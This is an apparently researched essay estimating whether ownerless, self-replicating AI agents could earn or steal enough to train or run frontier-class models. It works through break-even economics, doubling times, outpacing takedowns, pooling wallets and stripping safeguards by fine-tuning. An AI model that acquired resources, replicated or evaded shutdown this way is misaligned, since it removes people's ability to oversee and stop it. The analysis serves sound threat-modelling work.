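# Illicit revenue and stolen compute compared with the cost of frontier-class AI models

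## The question and the quantities it compares

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to pursue a goal over many steps. It can browse the web, write and run code, send messages and, if permitted, spend money. Almost every agent today is run by a person or company that pays its bills and can switch it off. An ownerless agent runs, earns and spends with no person or organisation in control of it. The question here is how much money such agents could earn or steal, and how much AI capability that money would buy. Answering it requires comparing the income and computing power the agents could obtain with the price of a frontier-class model, one close in ability to the best publicly available models at the date in question.

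An agent is ownerless when no one controls it, whoever holds the legal title. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines autonomy similarly: an agent is autonomous when no principal (a person or body on whose behalf it acts) retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. An agent that has run unattended for a year on its owner's instructions does not qualify if the owner can still override its goals, because that owner is still a principal. An agent built by another agent is autonomous from the start if its builder kept no authority over it.

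An agent could end up in this position if its developer launches it and walks away, if someone steals a model's trained parameters and loses track of the copies, or if its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents that continue without a principal "feral", by analogy with domesticated animals that establish wild populations. Because there may be no direct way to shut such agents down, the paper predicts that control will shift to the services they depend on, such as digital currency issuers that can freeze a balance.

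Money matters because it is one way for an AI to go from a few copies to many, or from a mediocre model to a better one. A copy is one agent working continuously, and many copies can share one set of chips. The idea goes back to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which grouped acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and coping with new obstacles under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, includes earning money among the components of autonomous replication and adds the evolutionary point that copies that earn more efficiently would crowd out those that earn less.

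Buying servers may not take much intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that, once a human has started the first, rent more servers with Bitcoin according to inherited economic parameters. The experiment ran on a replica of the payment network and server market, so it provides evidence about the mechanism but little about how real sellers would react.

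### A dollar an hour

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people in AI safety were neglecting agents that copy themselves. For Segerie, one of the main variables is whether an agent can earn enough to pay for its own chips. If a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, rents for $1 an hour and an agent can earn $1 an hour continuously and without help, the number of agents grows roughly exponentially. Segerie expected that number to level off at some point but still thought the outcome would be bad, because the remaining agents would be hard to shut down, like an endemic virus.

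Taken literally, $1 an hour only covers an agent's own rent, so it needs a surplus to make copies. Suppose an agent earns $1.50 an hour and must pay a month's rent in advance for each new copy, which is $720 for 720 hours. Saving 50 cents an hour, it can pay for a copy after 60 days. If every copy does as well, the population doubles every 60 days, and one agent becomes 64 in a year and about 4,000 in two. If each agent earns $3 an hour, the doubling time drops to 15 days.

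The condition "if every copy does as well" is doubtful. Copies of one agent have the same skills and will go after the same jobs or victims. As their number grows, each earns less, and growth stops at roughly the point where one more copy would earn only enough to cover its rent. There might then be a great many agents with hardly any of them saving anything, so a large population of ownerless agents would be poor evidence of a large fortune.

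### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, wrote the condition out with its costs itemised. An agent funds itself when

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

On the left is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week. On the right is the cost of operating for the same period:

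- $C_{\text{inf}}$ is inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. The agent pays for it by the token (a fragment of text, the unit in which providers bill) or by the GPU-hour (one AI chip used for one hour).
- $C_{\text{tool}}$ covers outside tools and paid services, which can include other companies' language models.
- $C_{\text{cloud}}$ is rented servers and storage.
- $C_{\text{tx}}$ is transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency payments in mind.
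- $C_{\text{retry}}$ is the waste from failures and repeated attempts.

Inference and tool costs overlap when the model is itself a paid service, so an estimate should count that bill only once. The retry term is easy to forget but may be the largest of the five, because an agent that completes one job in ten has to recover the cost of ten attempts from a single fee. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model runs for about a dollar an hour under certain configurations. Segerie's round number is therefore realistic, at least for a model of that class.

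Expected revenue is an average, so an agent can run out of money before it is paid. An agent with costs of $1 an hour spends $8,760 a year. If it receives a single $10,000 payment each year, it satisfies the inequality but still needs enough reserves to cover nearly a year of costs.

Qu and colleagues add a separate requirement that, for a line of agents to persist, new copies must come online faster than existing ones are taken down, or $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. The two conditions interact, because shortening the copies' lives raises the income they need. If a copy pays $720 for a month of server time and loses the server after ten days, it has had 240 hours of work for the money, so its real rent was $3 an hour.

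In Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that funds itself but lives on one host is still vulnerable, because it stops when someone shuts that host down, however much money it has. Replication across providers removes that weakness, and full "self-sovereignty" also requires that the agent can revise its own tools and tactics as conditions change. As of April 2026, they knew of no agent that had reached full self-sovereignty, and saw limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They answer sceptics by arguing that an agent need not be good at everything or profitable all the time, since it could get by on one narrow line of work, pursued when it pays. That seems right about survival, but a narrow line of work is a much weaker basis for making a fortune, because a few thousand copies of the agent would saturate it.

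### Takings, income, wealth and power

Revenue is harder to define for a criminal than for a freelancer. Gross takings are what victims pay or lose, before deductions. Net income is what remains after partners' shares, laundering, seizures and operating costs other than those of running the agents. Break-even is the point at which net income covers the cost of running the agents. Headline figures for cybercrime tend to be gross takings, so using them as $R$ in the inequality overstates the net income of ownerless agents.

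Annual income and accumulated wealth also pay for different things. Running copies is a continuing expense, while training a model requires a very large sum within a few months. A group of agents with a net income of $10 million a year could keep about 1,140 copies running, at $1 an hour each, for as long as the income lasts. To buy something that costs $50 million, the same group would have to save all its income for five years. It could run no copies during that time, so it is hard to see where the income would come from.

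It also matters who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe several arrangements for an agent's offspring: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share one, or each keeps a private wallet and pays a kind of tax into one shared with the developer. A thousand agents with $50,000 each hold $50 million in total, but none can make a $50 million purchase unless they pool their funds. Pooling requires trust and coordination, and it exposes the combined money to a single seizure. If the developer can empty a shared wallet, the developer also has a hold over the agents, so they are hardly ownerless.

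The gap between survival and strategic power is even wider. An agent can meet the break-even condition indefinitely and still matter very little. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that some self-replicating systems might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm. Strategic power would mean being able to compete with AI developers or hold out against a determined state. Agents would have to improve about as fast as the leading laboratories with a fraction of their computing power, while escaping the attention that heavy spending attracts. In response to the objection that such agents would be insignificant, Qu and colleagues point out that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal but had lasting effects. However, botnets did their damage without anybody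 having to finance a frontier model, so the precedent supports concern about cheap, persistent agents but leaves open whether rich ones are plausible.

### Five things the money could buy

"Buying frontier-class capability" can mean at least five different purchases. In order of the smallest outlay that gets a buyer started, they are:

1. Paying for access to a hosted model. The provider runs the model and bills for use. This gets the buyer the best models on public sale, until the provider objects.
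2. Running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download is free and the chips are not. Size sets the minimum bill, and Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs many chips at once.
3. Further training of an open-weight model, to make it better at particular work or to strip out its safeguards. The price runs from very little to a sizeable fraction of what the original developer spent.
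4. Training a near-frontier model from scratch. The buyer pays for the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, and also for the experiments and failed attempts before it. All of this together is R&D compute. Data and expertise come on top.
5. Leading the frontier, which means outspending or outthinking the best-funded developers in the world and continuing to do so, because they will not stop.

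The order can reverse per unit of work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the cost of a long hacking exercise of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so even an agent content with open-weight models might prefer to buy access rather than run them on its own chips.

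The choice depends on who can later revoke each purchase as well as on price. AISI points out that developers of closed models can monitor use, ban users and withdraw a model, and that they permanently lose all of these options once the weights are public. An ownerless agent might sensibly accept a weaker model if nobody could switch it off.

Confusing these purchases can produce answers a thousandfold apart, so whether "criminal agents could afford a frontier model" is true may depend on which purchase is meant. The computing power alone shows the difference, and measuring it in GPU-hours keeps rental prices out of the comparison. One chip used for a year provides 8,760 GPU-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly the rate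 of an Nvidia H100 in training, that would take 6.7 million GPU-hours, or 770 times the single chip's year. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI gives $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and labels the number speculative. At the same rate, that is nearly 350 million GPU-hours, about 40,000 times the single chip's year, not counting the experiments that preceded training.

### A target that moves

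Which models count as "frontier" depends on the date. A sum that would have paid for a leading model in mid-2025 pays for an ordinary one at the end of 2026, and the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 was released in December 2025, five months after Grok 4. In Epoch AI's data, the two score about the same on an index of general capability, within the margin of error, but DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated training compute is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. DeepSeek's developers could draw on what others had already found out, which is a large part of why it costs less to match an existing model than to be the first to reach its level.

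Ownerless agents would get most of the benefit of this without paying for it, since they can download what the followers publish. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore one of the most important numbers in the estimate. Measurements in 2026 mostly fall between three and seven months.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag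 grows to six months.

Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because closed developers do not always release their best models and open-weight developers seem to tune harder for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* supports the suspicion about tuning. Across 17 benchmarks, it found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not public.

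AISI measured hacking ability only. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Both results improve on the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI regards the network exercise as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises and the simulated networks had no defenders. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

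The lowest range comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert estimated that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He based this on the release materials and early rankings, before the model's weights were out, so his estimate should count for less than a measurement.

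Later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones still disagree. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models complete half the time. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that extrapolation looks fragile because Epoch AI's average lag had risen to four months, from three for the period from 2023 to October 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to match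 scores that closed frontier models had already reached. It found 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

Four months is a reasonable working figure for general ability. The upper end of the range is probably a better guide for ownerless agents, because they would have to complete long chains of action to get paid, often through crime, and the lags are longer on long tasks and hacking. A lag in months also understates the gap in capability when progress speeds up, because more progress happens in the same four months. These lags are for the best open-weight models, which are too big for a single cheap GPU. Models small enough for consumer hardware take up to a year to match the frontier, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

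The lag makes it hard to justify training a model from scratch. Suppose a group of agents wants to match today's best public model and needs a year to save the money and train. If the lag stays near six months, a model of that quality will be free to download about halfway through. To make the spending worthwhile, the group would have to aim well above the present frontier, which would bring its costs closer to those of building the leading model. This would change much only if developers stopped publishing weights. The lag would then grow by a month every month, and money would matter much more.

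The estimate proceeds in these steps:

1. Price the training of a near-frontier model and the running of many copies of an open-weight one.
2. Estimate criminals' gross takings and deduct what is lost on the way to net income.
3. Judge how much of that income agents could capture or add to, and what they could earn legitimately.
4. Value the computing power they could steal.
5. Ask whether sellers would let them turn money into chips.
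6. Compare the result with each of the five purchases.

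## What it costs to train a near-frontier model

Developers rarely publish what they paid to train a model. Most estimates therefore work the bill out from the amount of arithmetic in the run, the speed of the chips and the price of an hour of chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that Epoch AI uses:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

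FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Peak FLOP/s is the chip's specified maximum number of operations per second, utilisation is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Dividing FLOP by the product of the other three gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price per GPU gives the cost in dollars.

### A worked example

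DeepSeek V4-Pro is a convenient model to price because its developer disclosed its size and how much text it was trained on. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

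Suppose the developer rents Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, the run takes

$$\frac{9.7 \times 10^{24}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \times 3{,}600} \approx 10.9 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

At $2.35 an hour, the roughly 11 million GPU-hours needed would cost about $26 million. Ten thousand chips would finish the training in about 45 days. The earlier estimate for the same model, 6.7 million GPU-hours, is lower because it assumed about 40% utilisation. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for H800s, which have slower memory and slower links between chips than H100s.

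A bigger model costs proportionately more to train. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Assuming 48 trillion training tokens, training a model of that size would take $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is about 34 million GPU-hours, or $79 million.

Either result could easily be off by a factor of two. Denain and Wu put the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The V4-Pro run costs $12 million with the lowest rent and best utilisation in their ranges, and $55 million with the highest rent and worst utilisation. For a model trained in an 8-bit format, Denain and Wu raise the peak rate to $1.513 \times 10^{15}$, which would cut the cost by about a third at the same utilisation.

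The six-operations rule covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which developers set the model tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Chips spend much of this stage generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. At 5%, an operation costs five times as much as it does at 25%. Reinforcement learning with a tenth as many operations as pre-training would then raise the total cost by half.

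This stage has become complex. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can act) while training and evaluating K3. On the central assumptions, V4-Pro's final training run therefore probably cost more than $26 million.

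### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost for a capable model is much lower. When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it reported using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure still appears in advice to governments, including the guide *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

DeepSeek's arithmetic is correct, but its figure covers only the chip time for the final training run, priced at an assumed rental rate. As DeepSeek pointed out, it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of obtaining data and the price of buying the chips.

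The $5.6 million figure is also old. It covers only part of the cost of training V3, which is two years out of date and no longer anywhere near the frontier. By the formula above, V4-Pro needed about four times as much chip time as V3, so $5.6 million understates the price of a frontier model in 2026.

Similarly, reports in November 2025 put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official. He said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The number is believable for pre-training alone. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives $8 million on the central assumptions and a little under $4 million on the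 most favourable ones.

### Experiments and failed attempts

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu tried to measure how much of the R&D compute budget this work takes. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI already had an estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

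For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the share-sale documents and estimated the cost of each released model's final run with the formula. They compared each year's spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later, because developers spend the money some months before a release. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the utilisation rates, rental prices and, where a developer had disclosed too little, run sizes.

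| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If these shares are typical, a developer's whole R&D compute bill is between four and ten times the cost of its final runs. This is well above the range in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which assumed that the total computation behind a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. The two ratios measure slightly different things, since Denain and Wu count money, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. They also count everything a company spends on R&D, including work that never feeds into a released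 model. Even so, an estimate that uses the older multiplier will probably be too low.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the true share, because the total still includes the research behind the video models. For a developer interested only in language models, the share is probably between 12% and 23%, and I would not trust a more exact figure.

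Dividing the cost of the V4-Pro run by the two smaller firms' shares gives $110 million to $210 million for all R&D compute. The same calculation gives $350 million to $640 million for the larger run, and $25 million to $45 million for DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run.

### Staff, data and the chips themselves

The estimates also omit researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues examined four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost when shares given to employees were included. According to Epoch AI's more recent breakdown of company accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of that year. Staff therefore added 34% and 39% to the R&D compute bill, though these sums also cover employees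 who weren't involved in research.

The following table adds staff at those rates. It uses the central assumptions, so the uncertainty about utilisation and rent comes on top.

| | Run the size of V4-Pro's | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| GPU-hours | 10.9 million | 34 million |
| Final training run | $26 million | $79 million |
| All R&D compute | $110–210 million | $350–640 million |
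| R&D compute and staff | $150–290 million | $470–900 million |

Ownerless agents that did their own research would have no payroll, but they would have to pay for inference and give up the money that the copies doing research could otherwise earn. Whether that costs less than human researchers depends on how good the agents are, so it would be a mistake to leave staff costs out of the estimate entirely.

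The table leaves out the cost of data because the companies' accounts do not separate it from things like marketing. MiniMax and Z.ai had $86 million and $48 million of other expenses in the same periods, and some of that may have been spent on data.

Training costs also depend on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues calculated both and found that owners' costs (the chips' loss of value during the run, plus electricity) averaged about half of what public rental prices would suggest. By their estimate, GPT-4's final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and electricity, but the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. A developer that owns its chips can use them again for the next model, whereas a newcomer has to find the $800 million first. Up-front costs are now far larger, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts them at $38 billion for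 a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, with another $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses.

Rental prices are the right basis for estimating the training cost for ownerless agents, because they are unlikely to build a data centre. The estimate assumes that somebody will rent them ten thousand chips for six weeks, which having the money does not guarantee.

### What the leading developers spend

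The sums in the table are small next to a leading developer's budget. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used for its breakdown. Epoch AI treats all of that as R&D compute and estimates that Anthropic also spent $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. It calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come second-hand from projections the company made near the end of the year.

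Better figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

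These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the $4.1 billion. R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. That share has probably fallen since then because revenue has grown quickly, but even a third of the third-quarter total would be more than $3 billion.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports an even larger figure from the same filing. That figure adds up commitments for future years, so it is a poor guide to what a model costs today.

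Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the electric power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. If OpenAI could use all of that computing power for one job at 25% utilisation, it would complete V4-Pro's pre-training in less than seven hours.

Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and found that the cost of the final training run for a developer that owns its hardware had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, the cost of the largest run would pass $1 billion in 2027. Other measures of cost give different growth rates.

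Growth since then seems to have been slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that, adjusted for inflation, the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's had in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have increased the cost 18-fold. Many developers no longer disclose enough to estimate their costs, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs.

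Meanwhile, Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If both sets of figures are right, the final training run is becoming a smaller share of a leading developer's compute spending. Estimates based only on the largest training runs would then understate how quickly the leaders are pulling ahead of other developers.

Poleg's series also shows how much cost estimates depend on whether the compute is priced as rented or owned. Its most expensive run comes to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the rental formula gives $1.3 billion for Grok 4, assuming a speculative $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A reader who missed the difference in method might conclude that costs had tripled.

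### Whether followers pay less

Ownerless agents would be followers, and in absolute terms it is clearly cheaper to follow the frontier than to lead it. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Moonshot AI had only about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best closed models. Only days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier.

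The simplest way for a developer behind the frontier to save money is to use published research. Moonshot AI's K3 uses a technique from DeepSeek-V2 for compressing what the model keeps in memory, and it builds on DeepSeek-V3's way of sharing work among the parts of the network. Moonshot AI then published its own improvements, which anyone can now use, including an AI agent with no owner. It credits them with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2.

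Another way is to train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Assuming five cents per exchange, 13 million would cost $650,000, a tiny fraction of the R&D compute bill. However, the provider can close the accounts, and the answers help only a developer that can afford to train on them.

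If followers avoid most of the experimenting, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute than they do at the frontier. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does, since it is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Without its video models, MiniMax's share looks much like the other two. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies with wide margins of error are weak evidence, which seems right. An estimate that a follower's model costs little more than its final run needs evidence that followers skip most of the experiments, and so far there isn't much.

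The hundredfold gap in training compute between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 probably also overstates the saving from training a near-frontier model instead of a frontier one. xAI is widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with an enormous amount of computing power. The saving would be smaller compared with a frontier model trained more efficiently.

Costs are also rising for developers behind the frontier. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $216 million for the year to June 2025, and Epoch AI's breakdown places $183 million of that in the last six months. Spending therefore rose more than fivefold from the $33 million of the previous six months. MiniMax's trend is harder to determine because one source's twelve-month figure is almost the same as the other's nine-month figure. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2. Its technical report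 argues that open developers have relied too heavily on cheap improvements after pre-training, and that they will fall further behind the best closed models unless they also pay for larger pre-training runs.

Following the frontier is cheap mainly because the follower accepts a smaller model at a later date. A group of agents that wanted just one model could skip some of the experiments that a company with a range of products has to run. But it would start without a tested training system or experience of large runs, and failed runs are expensive. I would keep the full range in the table for a newcomer, and treat anything below $100 million as the cost for an organisation that already knows how to train such a model.

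### The price of further training

Starting from an existing model's weights avoids most of this cost. Lu and colleagues, comparing the options for governments, judge that adapting an open-weight model is far more cost-efficient than training one from scratch. Adaptation ranges from continued pre-training on a large body of new text to fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. Some fine-tuning methods change only a small number of added parameters and leave the rest alone.

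The formula gives a rough cost of $780, or about 330 GPU-hours, for training all of V4-Pro on another billion tokens. Ten billion tokens cost $7,800, and a trillion cost $780,000. Small jobs cost more than the formula suggests, because a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs a large group of chips to hold it, however short the job. Failed attempts add to the cost here too. Still, a few thousand dollars can pay for a modest adjustment to the model, which a single successful agent could afford.

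Making a model substantially better at difficult work costs much more. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a quarter of the computation behind the result came from the original model and the rest from Cursor's own training.

Kimi K2's pre-training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so three times as much is $9 \times 10^{24}$. At 25% utilisation and $2.35 an hour, that costs about $24 million, nearly as much as V4-Pro's entire pre-training. The true cost is probably higher, because Moonshot AI had trained K2.5 further than K2 and because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. For that money, Cursor got a model specialised in programming. A group of agents specialising in one profitable line of work might profit from a similar investment,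 but it would need tens of millions of dollars up front.

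## What it costs to run many copies of an open-weight model

The cost of running a copy of an open-weight model depends mainly on how many copies can share a set of chips, which varies widely between models.

### What limits the number of copies

A model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Moonshot AI stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits each, or half a byte, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the weights. Even a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s is too small, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and takes up 160 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so it fits on a single B300, which has 288 gigabytes.

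Newer releases haven't changed these requirements much. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives it the same size as K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the size is unchanged because the new model is K3 with more training. K3.1 Pro should therefore cost the same per hour to run as K3.

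At two operations per active parameter, K3 (104 billion active parameters) needs about 208 billion operations per token, and V4-Flash (13 billion) needs 26 billion. But memory often limits a chip's speed more than arithmetic does. While a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve every copy that needs the same parameters at that moment. Running copies together in this way, called batching, lowers the cost of each one. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore rates chips on memory and the links between them as well as on raw speed.

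K3 needs many copies running at once before batching helps much. Nearly every layer has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and K3 picks 16 of them for each token. If 48 copies each write one token, they make 768 picks in total, which is less than one per expert, so they seldom share a fetch of the same parameters from memory. Several hundred copies share fetches much more often. This is probably part of why Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. K3 will still run on fewer.

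Running more copies on a chip makes each copy slower. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* measures this trade-off. When each copy writes 200 tokens a second, a chip processes 976 tokens a second in total, counting both the tokens the copies read and those they write. At 50 tokens a second per copy the total is 3,976, and at 30 it is 6,192. An agent running at 30 tokens a second therefore costs about a sixth as much per token as one running at 200.

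Each copy also needs memory for its context, which is everything the model takes into account when it writes the next token. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. In AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from its own staff's programming sessions, the median request contains 142,000 tokens of input and produces 444 tokens of output. Reprocessing all that input each time would be prohibitively expensive, so the chips cache their intermediate results and reuse them for more than 96% of the input. Each copy needs its own space in the cache, which has to fit in the memory left over after the weights are loaded.

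Quilici and colleagues describe DeepSeek V4-Pro running on two kinds of eight-chip server. The B200 server had room in memory for 22 million tokens of history and handled 196 agents. The B300 server has only 50% more memory, but it had room for 43 million tokens and handled 384 agents, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. Both servers held about 112,000 tokens per agent. A server can handle more agents when their histories are shorter. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip for V4-Pro in a test where requests averaged 27,000 tokens, compared with 21 per chip in the AgentX run described below, although the AgentX run also required a higher speed.

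Agents also spend time waiting for tools. In the tests that Nvidia used, the wait is typically one second and never more than five, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. An agent that emails a customer may wait a day for a reply, and other copies can use the chips in the meantime. A business with slow correspondence could therefore run many more agents on the same chips than in the benchmark tests. But the rent is the same whether or not the chips are busy, so a group with too few agents pays for unused capacity.

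### Rental prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected prices to fall because better chips were arriving. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for open-weight models and AI agents, and to a jump in memory prices that delayed new servers.

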